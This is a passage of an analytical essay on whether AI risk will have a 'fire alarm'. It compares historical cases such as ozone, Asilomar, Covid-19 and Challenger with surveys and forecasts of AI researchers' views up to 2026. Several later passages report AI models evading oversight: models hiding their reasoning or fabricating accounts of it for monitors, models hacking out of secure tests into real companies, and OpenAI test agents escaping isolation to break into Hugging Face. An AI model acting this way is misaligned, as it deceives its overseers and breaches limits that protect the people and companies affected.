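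DuPont had other reasons to change its mind. In 1986 its scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. Its managers also expected strict American regulation and knew that CFCs had become a poor business. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but customers wouldn't buy them while CFCs remained available. An international limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe consider this commercial interest central to DuPont's decision, and embarrassment has no obvious part in it.

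Americans gave up most CFC sprays years before there was anything like common knowledge of the danger, as Grace's model predicts, but governments agreed to limit world production only after the ozone hole was discovered. Giving up the sprays gained time and showed that substitutes could work, but it didn't stop world CFC use from growing. Governments agreed to the treaty before scientists had proved what caused the hole, and Benedick says they moved rapidly to strengthen it once the proof came.

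### Recombinant DNA, from a phone call to a moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into living bacteria. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, describes how one scientist's worry about this step led to an international pause in research.

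Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Berg's, described the planned experiment in a course Robert Pollack was teaching. Pollack thought it extremely dangerous and telephoned Berg to say so. Berg was annoyed and somewhat disbelieving, but he talked to colleagues and decided not to go ahead. He based the decision only on a complaint and his own inability to rule out the danger, without any new experimental result or public backing.

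More people became involved in January 1973, when Berg organised a conference on laboratory hazards, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That June, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. This changed the evidence about risk, because far more laboratories could now do such experiments. Participants discussed the hazards informally that evening. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and by a smaller majority to publish the letter.

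The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could spread antibiotic resistance or toxins among bacteria that lacked them, and the other involved DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

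Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to end it. The organisers doubted the group would agree and hoped to avoid a vote, but participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly supported resuming research under strict safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines in July 1976 and made them a condition of funding. Companies were not bound by them but followed them too.

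Nearly everything up to the summer of 1974 fits Grace's model. A private objection led to a private decision, then to discussions among specialists and a public letter, and nobody had shown that the research had harmed anyone. But the letter worked rather like an alarm. It appeared in a journal that scientists in the field read, carried the names of eleven prominent researchers, and described exactly which experiments to stop. Anyone who paused could expect others to know about the request and to notice if somebody ignored it. The letter came close to creating common knowledge of what the field's leaders expected, though it could not create common knowledge of a danger, because experts disagreed about it.

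Gradual concern was enough to stop Berg's experiment and produce the letter, but a public signal probably helped to stop everybody else, because a laboratory that stopped alone might lose a discovery to a rival. The case therefore supports Grace's suggestion that people can build alarms more than the idea that they don't need any.

Asilomar also shows how social pressure can favour caution. Stanley Cohen, who signed the letter but later criticised the conference, said that people with contrary views there "were afraid to say so". Cohen and Boyer both disliked the proceedings, so they are not neutral witnesses. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg were also willing to join Cohen in voting against the organisers' statement. But if Cohen was even partly right, some scientists supported restrictions because they were embarrassed to look careless, which is the opposite of fear shame.

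Other motives helped. Grace's case study describes how the law professor Roger Dworkin frightened participants on the last night by explaining who might be liable if the research injured someone. They produced recommendations the next day. Many also wanted to regulate themselves before outsiders did. A scientist could have either motive without thinking an accident likely or worrying about colleagues' opinions.

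The pause was also easier than many precautions would be. The field was small, and the experiments were about to happen, so nobody had to plan for a distant danger. Most participants expected research to continue, and it is unclear whether they would have given up a large part of it. The research turned out to be fairly safe, so we can't tell whether the rules would have prevented a serious accident.

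Such restraint is unusual. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds only six somewhat similar cases. It says such efforts are more likely when the field is small, the risk is salient, respected scientists support them, and government might otherwise step in. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts at least two times when scientists called for a pause until they could meet to discuss the issues, along with several other possible cases.

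### The reply that rare alarms are the problem

A commenter on Grace's essay accepted that most dangers have no fire alarm but thought this was bad news. The commenter argued that mechanisms for creating common knowledge are expensive to build, so we shouldn't expect them where nobody has paid for one, and that their absence may be why societies respond badly. The commenter saw little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster without such a mechanism, and cited Covid-19, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl nuclear accident and climate change as counterexamples.

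This is a good reply to the claim that a lack of alarms is normal and therefore harmless. A town without smoke detectors may have plenty of people who notice fires by themselves and still lose more houses than it should. Grace accepts that an event creating worldwide common knowledge would speed things up, and suggests building alarms if people think they are important. It is harder to say whether a lack of common knowledge was the problem in the commenter's examples.

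Covid-19 had an official alarm, the World Health Organization's declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which is meant to alert every country that it may need to act. Boyd (2021), in *The COVID-19 house fire and the unbearable silence of fire alarms*, points out that the declaration came on 30 January 2020, at the emergency committee's second meeting rather than its first. Critics thought the declaration late and its acronym obscure. Taiwan had started checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, a month before the declaration. Italy and Britain did not take their strongest measures, national lockdowns, until more than five weeks after it, on 9 March and 23 March.

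A lack of knowledge was part of the problem. In January and February, governments did not know how often people without symptoms spread the virus, and they tested too few people to see how far it had travelled. They may also have lacked permission to act. Some governments had faced criticism for buying too much vaccine during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and a minister who closes schools over a handful of cases risks looking hysterical. What people found embarrassing depended on what others around them did. Grace felt embarrassed to wear a heavy-duty respirator where others wore none, but a friend found it just as hard to go without a mask where others wore one.

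Authority and incentives were weaker still. The World Health Organization could recommend measures but could not make governments adopt them. Closing businesses imposed immediate, obvious costs, while the deaths it prevented would be invisible. A stronger declaration would have helped with some of this, but countries had also not agreed beforehand how they would respond to one. Grace makes a similar point about Hiroshima, perhaps the clearest opportunity for the whole world to take nuclear weapons seriously. Even if the bombing was an alarm, it is not obvious what response would have been equivalent to leaving a building when a fire alarm sounds.

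Challenger is a stranger example, because people did raise the alarm. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in the next morning's cold. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters would not work properly. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers after a private discussion. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

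Everyone on that conference call knew about the warning and knew that the others had heard it. The engineers lacked conclusive data, but fear of embarrassment did not keep them quiet. They had no authority to stop the launch. Their managers had to please a customer, and NASA wanted to keep to its schedule. The senior officials who gave final approval had not heard about the engineers' objection. A rule that any such objection must reach those officials, or must halt the countdown, would have been more useful than another signal to the people on the call.

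Missing permission explains the other two examples no better. Chernobyl's operators did not know that a design flaw could make an emergency shutdown briefly increase the reactor's power, and Soviet officials who knew about the flaw had not properly warned them. With climate change, the basic evidence has been public for decades, but each country pays for its own emissions cuts and shares the benefit with everybody else, so each has an incentive to leave the work to others. Common knowledge of the danger does not remove that incentive, although a dependable agreement about who will cut what might.

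The commenter's examples show that gradual concern often fails or comes too late. They are weaker evidence that the kind of alarm Yudkowsky describes would have prevented the failures. A trigger that people had agreed on in advance, with someone who had the duty and power to respond, would have been more useful for Covid-19 and Challenger.

### Two lists chosen by hand

Grace's main list contains climate change, ozone, recombinant DNA, Covid-19, nuclear weapons and AI. She says she happens to know something about these cases, and that thinking of examples is not her strength. The commenter picked well-known failures. Covid-19 and climate change appear on both lists because each involved a great deal of both caution and harm.

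Even an accurate list of successes without alarms can't show that alarms are unimportant. Suppose experts warn of 200 dangers, and 20 of the warnings lead to a signal that everyone recognises.

| | Governments act in time | Governments do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common signal | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| No common signal | 36 | 144 | 180 |

Of the 50 successes, 36 happened without a common signal, so someone who collected successes would find, as Grace does, that most had no alarm. But governments acted in time on 70% of the dangers that had a signal and only 20% of those that did not, much as the commenter would expect. Grace and the commenter could both be right about their own examples. To know how much difference a signal makes, we would need the numbers of successes and failures both with and without a signal, and a list of only successes or only failures leaves some of these out.

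AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, has tried to study the question more systematically by defining a class of early efforts against risks and looking for cases that fit. One case is the work of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction and foresaw its use in explosives by 1934. By 1936, three years before Fermi's mistaken forecast about uranium, he had persuaded the British War Office to keep the patent secret. His case shows that a person can act long before the experts agree. But a search for people who acted early leaves out the dangers that nobody acted on early.

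To get a fair sample, researchers would have to select warnings before looking at what happened next. They could collect every warning of large-scale harm in a fixed set of scientific journals and government reports over several decades, and draw cases at random. The sample would include warnings that led to no action and dangers that turned out to be imaginary, since a society that responds to every warning would otherwise look wise. It would still miss dangers that nobody wrote about, so researchers would also need to take a sample of disasters and work backwards.

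They would also have to decide in advance what counts as a common signal and as acting in time. Otherwise they could too easily count the ozone hole as a signal because a treaty followed it, and exclude the emergency declaration of January 2020 because so little action followed. One group could date the evidence and the signals without knowing the outcome, while another group dated the actions.

Finally, researchers would have to compare dangers with similar evidence, similar drawbacks to acting and similar numbers of people who had to cooperate, because large, obvious dangers are more likely both to produce a common signal and to get a response without one. If societies still acted faster when there was a signal, the commenter would have a strong case. To support the permission view in particular, researchers would also need records of what decision-makers privately believed before and after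 each signal, to see whether they acted because they had become more worried or because they could finally admit they already were.

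## Whether AI researchers' reserve is doubt or fear of embarrassment

Yudkowsky's suspicion that researchers called AGI distant mainly to sound respectable rested on a conference panel and a survey.

Most of the famous researchers on the panel agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered, far more tentatively than the panel had talked about AGI. They named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with pronouns that take common sense to interpret. Programs were then scoring 50% to 60%, and within months a paper reported up to 70%. Yudkowsky thought the panellists had started to consider what AI could do only when he asked, and had until then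 been trying to dampen hype and please the audience.

The survey covered 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Some forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 121 years. Others forecast when machines could do the same for every task, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 44 years. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Yudkowsky took the gap to mean that respondents had no real estimate and were giving whatever answer felt socially right.

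### Why a panel might fall silent

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, replied that the panellists had behaved well. Even someone with a perfectly detailed model of AI progress would not have this answer ready. They would have to search many unimpressive tasks for the easiest one still out of reach, and decide whether "very confident" meant 90% or 99%. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room, and his company might take any task they named as a challenge.

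They had little to gain by answering, either. A safe answer sounds feeble, and a bold one may fail in public. If ten panellists each named a task and were rightly 98% sure of it, the chance that at least one of them would turn out to be wrong is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

In Mowshowitz's account, the panellists worry about the embarrassment of a failed prediction. Naming something that AI can't do doesn't make anyone look frightened, and if anything it is reassuring, so shame about seeming afraid is a poor explanation for their silence.

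Yudkowsky's stronger point was the contrast in tone. He argued that anyone who knows what AI can't do in ten years should find it easy to say what it can't do in two. That is true, since a panellist who was sure AGI was decades away could have answered "AGI". But Yudkowsky had asked for the *least* impressive example, and a person can be sure that AGI is decades away without knowing exactly what AI will be able to do in two years.

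Mowshowitz nevertheless accepts Yudkowsky's main conclusions that there will be no fire alarm, that work should start now, and that most talk about AGI does not come from models of AI progress. He also thinks the incentives favour predicting distant dates for AGI, because someone who says it is near looks foolish if it doesn't arrive and gets little credit if it does.

Yudkowsky's readers found a more specific problem with the survey. Before respondents dated the automation of all occupations, they had dated the automation of four particular occupations, and then of one they named themselves because they expected it to be automated especially late. To be consistent, they had to give a date for all occupations at least as late as the one for that occupation. The reader who suggested this explanation still thought the gap showed that respondents hadn't thought for long.

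The gap persisted in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which asked 2,778 researchers nearly identical questions and got median dates of 2047 and 2116, depending on the wording. So researchers' dates for AGI are unreliable, but that doesn't mean they were trying to please anyone. AI Impacts reports combined results, so colleagues would not have learned who gave the late dates.

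### An open case for waiting

Some people hold back from working on AI risk and explain why in public. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had argued with Yudkowsky about AI for more than a decade, did so in AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Hanson agreed that AI would eventually deserve a lot of effort, but he thought that people would know more about the problem later and that money and talent saved now could do more good then.

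Hanson's argument needs only a simple inequality. Let *g* be how many times more useful a given effort becomes if people save it for later, and let *q* be the chance that AI arrives before they use it, when it would be worth nothing. Waiting is better if

(1 − *q*)*g* > 1.

If *q* is 5%, waiting is better as long as later effort is at least 6% more useful. If *q* is 50%, later effort has to be more than twice as useful. The inequality does not include other people's opinions.

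The size of *q* depends on lumpiness, Hanson's term for how much progress comes in large jumps. Suppose AGI is two centuries away on average. If it could arrive all at once, with a 1 in 200 chance each year, the chance of it arriving within a decade is about 5%. If progress is a long series of small steps and people are nowhere near the end, that chance is close to zero. Hanson thought small steps more likely. He pointed out that the best locomotives had improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and that earlier AI booms had also produced demonstrations that amazed people. He put human-level AI at least a century away.

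Hanson compared early work on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. Yudkowsky preferred an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Each analogy is fair if we accept its timeline. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how soon and how suddenly AI will arrive, which is a question of evidence.

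Hanson worried that early false alarms about AI would teach the public to treat such warnings as scaremongering and ignore them when the danger was real. The students who had learned to stay in their rooms when the fire alarm rang suggest that this fear is reasonable.

The case of one economist who enjoys arguing can't show why thousands of researchers kept quiet. But people can have reasons other than doubt or embarrassment for not acting. One person who replied to Yudkowsky's essay thought AI was further away than Yudkowsky did, agreed that useful safety research was already possible, and worked on applications anyway, "mainly because it's the job I can do".

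### What researchers say without their names

Comparing researchers' public and private answers could help separate the two explanations. If researchers hold back mainly because they fear embarrassment, they should express more worry when they answer anonymously or earn a reward for accuracy. If they hold back because they doubt the danger, their private answers should match their public ones.

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some of the researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 people, so a minority gave much higher figures.

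A 5% chance of extinction is a serious risk. With the invented numbers used earlier, leaving a building becomes worthwhile at a 5% chance of fire, and extinction is far worse than a fire. The median researcher in the survey Yudkowsky cited had also given 5% to an outcome as bad as extinction, so researchers were privately admitting a serious risk when few discussed it publicly. This supports Yudkowsky a little, although a person can consistently think that AGI is both dangerous and distant.

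However, the median was still 5% in 2023, after well-known researchers had publicly warned of extinction and made the worry much more respectable. If embarrassment had been lowering even the anonymous answers, we would expect them to have risen by then.

Other anonymous answers don't reveal much hidden alarm either. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two about equal and 9% saw more risks. When the team asked an open question about what worried researchers most, only 3% gave priority to existential risks (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This makes it hard to believe that most researchers were secretly terrified, though it is consistent with the 5% median, because someone can think extinction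 possible and still worry more about misinformation.

The researchers who answered may not be typical. AI Impacts invited about 20,000, and only about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how worried researchers were.

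Selection is an even bigger problem for public statements. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. That is ten times the anonymous median, whereas fear of embarrassment should make public estimates lower than anonymous ones. But people with extreme estimates have more reason to publish them. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk was also self-selected, and its average answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey was 50.5% before the event began.

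A fair comparison needs similar people to answer with and without their names. Survey researchers can do this with a list experiment. Half the respondents, chosen at random, read four unrelated statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with a sensitive statement added, such as "AI will probably kill everyone". If the first half agree with 2.0 statements on average and the second half with 2.3, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, though no one has had to say so individually. If far fewer than 30% of a similar group said so under their own names, embarrassment or some other penalty would be keeping people quiet.

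### Forecasts for a reward

The Forecasting Research Institute offered rewards in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

So the people whose reputations depended most on accuracy were the least worried. But because no one can be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, the Institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers to questions about the distant future. This gave them a new reason to pay attention to what others thought.

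The Institute then brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, and had them argue for weeks. The sceptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, compared with 20% for the concerned group. Neither side changed its estimate much. They looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

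Fear of looking alarmist can't easily explain the sceptics' position. Half the people in the discussion were openly worried, and the sceptics themselves gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%. Much of the disagreement was about how soon things might go wrong.

Since 2025 the Institute has also run a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of each group's beliefs. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI is better than any human software engineer and can develop new cures for cancer. The average expert gave a 28% chance of slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. A reader argued that this summary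 misreported the responses, so the percentages may not mean quite what they appear to.

The panel's 2026 forecasts are clearer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports predictions of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters had been much less worried than AI experts in the tournament, but now they expected faster progress than the experts did. They would be unlikely to have made such forecasts if their main concern were to sound sober.

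### Calm learned from colleagues

Even when researchers answer anonymously, their answers may reflect what they have learned from their colleagues. A researcher who has spent years among calm colleagues may sincerely conclude that there is little to fear. This is informational influence, and it would make the researcher's private answers match their public ones even if the colleagues were only pretending to be calm. Pluralistic ignorance would then have shaped the researcher's beliefs as well as their behaviour.

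When Asch let people write down their answers privately, most of the errors disappeared, because people could see the lines for themselves. AI researchers can't look at AGI in the same way, so they rely more on what their colleagues seem to think. The surveys are therefore good evidence that most researchers were not hiding strong fears, but weak evidence that they would have been as calm if their colleagues had spoken more openly.

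### Sincere doubt and correct doubt

A sincere doubt can still be wrong. Benjamin Todd, who has written about AI forecasts for years and was a member of the Institute's panel, checked 18 months of predictions against events. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

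| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
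| First solution by AI of an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The researchers who answered 2054 were wrong by almost three decades about an event that was less than two years away. This resembles Fermi's mistake about uranium, and it supports Yudkowsky's claim that experts may not recognise a breakthrough until shortly before it happens.

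Researchers' late forecasts do not show that they were embarrassed to give an earlier date. In March 2025, Todd publicly argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of believing company hype. He was willing to look alarmist, yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a maths problem by December 2027. He blames ordinary errors for his slow forecasts. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and he didn't fully appreciate that, under a steady trend, a test score that has doubled from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20%, rather than rise only to 12%.

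Some doubts were justified. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The people who expected the fastest progress also made errors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. People who doubted their timetable in 2025 were right, but those who expected little to happen were much further off.

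These forecasts concern what AI can do, and being wrong about that doesn't make someone wrong about the chance of extinction. Such errors do matter for Hanson's inequality, because faster progress raises *q* and leaves less time to use the effort people have saved. An estimate of a century or more is now very hard to defend. But Hanson also predicted that concrete problems would appear before it was too late to work on them, and some have appeared. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on how people can supervise powerful AI, warned that models from several developers had hacked out of secure tests and into real companies (Fortune, 2026). Researchers can now study failures they could only imagine in 2019. Waiting was a good plan only if they have enough time left, which is harder to know.

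### What company staff say in private

People who work at AI companies have seen models that outsiders haven't, so their private views could differ from the public ones for good reason. Workers at leading companies were already concerned by March 2024, when Perrigo's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* described a government-commissioned report that had found significant worries about safety among them.

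Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, made the most direct claim of a gap between private and public views in September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately, which is the behaviour Yudkowsky described. Coxon had been at the company for only four months, but Axios' reporters had spoken to dozens of people at the leading companies and found them increasingly frightened.

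Two of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Senior people may have better evidence, or they may feel freer to speak. They may also have been more worried from the start, since safety worries attracted many of Anthropic's early staff. In any case, embarrassment did not stop Hubinger or Marks from warning of extinction under their own names while they still worked there.

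Critics suspect that such warnings are advertising, since calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. This is a reason to discount public warnings, but not fears that people confide to colleagues, because those don't reach investors.

Two months later Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, because researchers had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

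This fits the permission view's prediction that people say more when nobody prints their names, but there may be other explanations. Reporters don't choose their sources at random, and worried employees have more reason to talk to them. An employee who wants to stay anonymous may also fear losing a job more than looking foolish. Speaking out can be expensive, too. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). In the rule for leaving, that loss is a practical cost, and an alarm that only made worry respectable would not reduce it.

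The staff's evidence had also changed. Their employers' leaders were already expressing alarm in public, and the sources described specific failures, such as models that hid their reasoning or invented a harmless-looking account of it for the people monitoring them. Opinion outside the companies may have shifted too. Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. In the 2024 survey, only 9% had thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The questions are too different to measure any change, and both better evidence and greater respectability could have contributed to it.

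The obstacles that people mention have changed as well. The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) said they wanted to overcome the difficulty of voicing concern about AI's most severe risks. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. They emphasised that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. His concern is closer to a coordination problem, like that of the baker who won't make hot dog buns until he knows the butcher is coming, than to the embarrassment of a student afraid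 to mention the smoke.

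## How the public and institutions responded to AI warnings, 2022 to 2026

Yudkowsky predicted that people would never, before the end, be able to call AGI imminent or act on that belief without fear of looking foolish. Others expected otherwise, and events since late 2022 allow a rough test of who was right.

### What people expected

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. In an online discussion some years before ChatGPT, he argued that people respond to a problem according to how bad it is and how clear the evidence is. He thought companies deployed biased AI systems, for example, because the benefit outweighed the harm, not because they believed they had solved the problem. The long-term dangers of AI would be very bad, but it wasn't yet obvious that they were real. If they were, he expected the evidence to grow and people to take them seriously. This is close to the evidence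 view, although Shah assumed gradual progress and said he was less sure whether there would be a fire alarm.

One critic replied that people who ignore the present evidence will ignore further evidence too, just as one more transitional fossil won't convince a creationist. The critic said more evidence would persuade a few more people, but one unpersuaded developer might be enough to cause a disaster. Another critic thought researchers would respond to the dangers with one quick fix after another until something seemed to work.

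Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote in 2022 that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon. He doubted there would be a strong consensus about this until such systems posed a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year. Even with a consensus, he saw a good chance that the world would respond in a "totally unproductive way". That could happen whether alarms give people evidence or permission, because people could believe in a danger, feel free to say so, and still do nothing useful about it.

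### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading company announced a pause.

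In *AI safety*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, explained why he had declined to sign the letter calling for a pause. He objected that nobody had consulted the companies that would have to agree, that "more powerful" had no clear meaning, and that the letter would have held OpenAI back while its competitors caught up. He also wasn't convinced that a serious danger might appear suddenly between one model and the next. He described himself as full of worry, so embarrassment about looking afraid can't have been what stopped him from signing.

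On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most influential AI researchers. At the end of March, people at a White House briefing had laughed when a reporter asked about Yudkowsky's warning that AI would kill everyone, but nobody laughed when a reporter asked about extinction after the statement came out.

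The statement offered no data and no argument, so all that readers could learn from it was who had signed. That can still be evidence, if the signers know more than the reader does. Suppose a reader gives a 5% chance that the danger is serious, and thinks that people like these would sign with probability 60% if it were serious and 20% if it were not. The odds after seeing the names are

(0.05/0.95) × (0.60/0.20) ≈ 0.158,

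which is a probability of about 14%. A reader who thinks the companies are advertising would use a ratio closer to 1 and learn very little. Researchers who already knew what Hinton and Bengio thought would learn nothing new about the danger either, but they would learn that everybody else now knew it too. So the statement could have worked as evidence for the public and as permission for researchers.

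Surveys give some support to this division. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Date of poll | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

People answer Pew's questions privately online, so the 14-point rise in concern over eight months probably means that many of them had become more worried. Concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. The poll can't show what caused the rise. ChatGPT had been out for only about two weeks at the time of the December poll, and GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came before the August one. Pew's question also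 covers every kind of worry about AI, including jobs and privacy.

In April 2023, before the statement, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. Many people were therefore already worried at about the time reporters were laughing at the idea. This looks like pluralistic ignorance, but to confirm that, YouGov would also have had to ask people how worried they thought others were.

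Researchers' answers followed a different pattern. Their anonymous median estimate of the risk had stayed at 5%, yet by late 2023 hundreds of them had signed a public warning. Something other than their estimate must have changed. This is some of the best evidence from the history of AI for the permission view.

This evidence is not conclusive, because researchers had also come to think that AI was closer. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median estimate of when machines would do every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047, which makes a 5% risk more urgent. Hinton said he had once thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away and no longer did. He also left Google so that he could speak freely, which has more to do with his position at the company than with fear of looking foolish.

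### A fire alarm that stopped ringing

In 2023 a reader of the debate wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to have been wrong and that there had been a fire alarm, but conceded that in 2017 they would never have predicted how mainstream AI risk would become. Another reader answered that the concern might last only about a year, and that people might dismiss the subject as a stale problem from 2023 by the time dangerous systems arrived a few years later. This reader had seen public concern about Covid-19 fall steeply and doubted that people stay worried in proportion to a danger.

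Governments responded at first. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Days later, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

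The second reader was therefore largely right about the American government and wrong about the public, whose concern hardly fell. Vance's remark is a good example of social pressure, because he made caution sound timid in front of other world leaders. If the 2023 statement gave politicians permission to worry, new leaders could easily withdraw it by making people feel silly for having worried, and the statement would then be of little use as a fire alarm.

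The polls also fit poorly with Shah's view. AI improved enormously between 2023 and 2025, but the share of Americans who were mostly concerned about it did not grow, much as his first critic would have expected. Forecasters and AI experts, who follow the evidence more closely, did move their predicted dates for powerful AI earlier, so Shah may have been right about a smaller group of people than he had in mind.

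### What followed the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a long report published on 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, according to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*.

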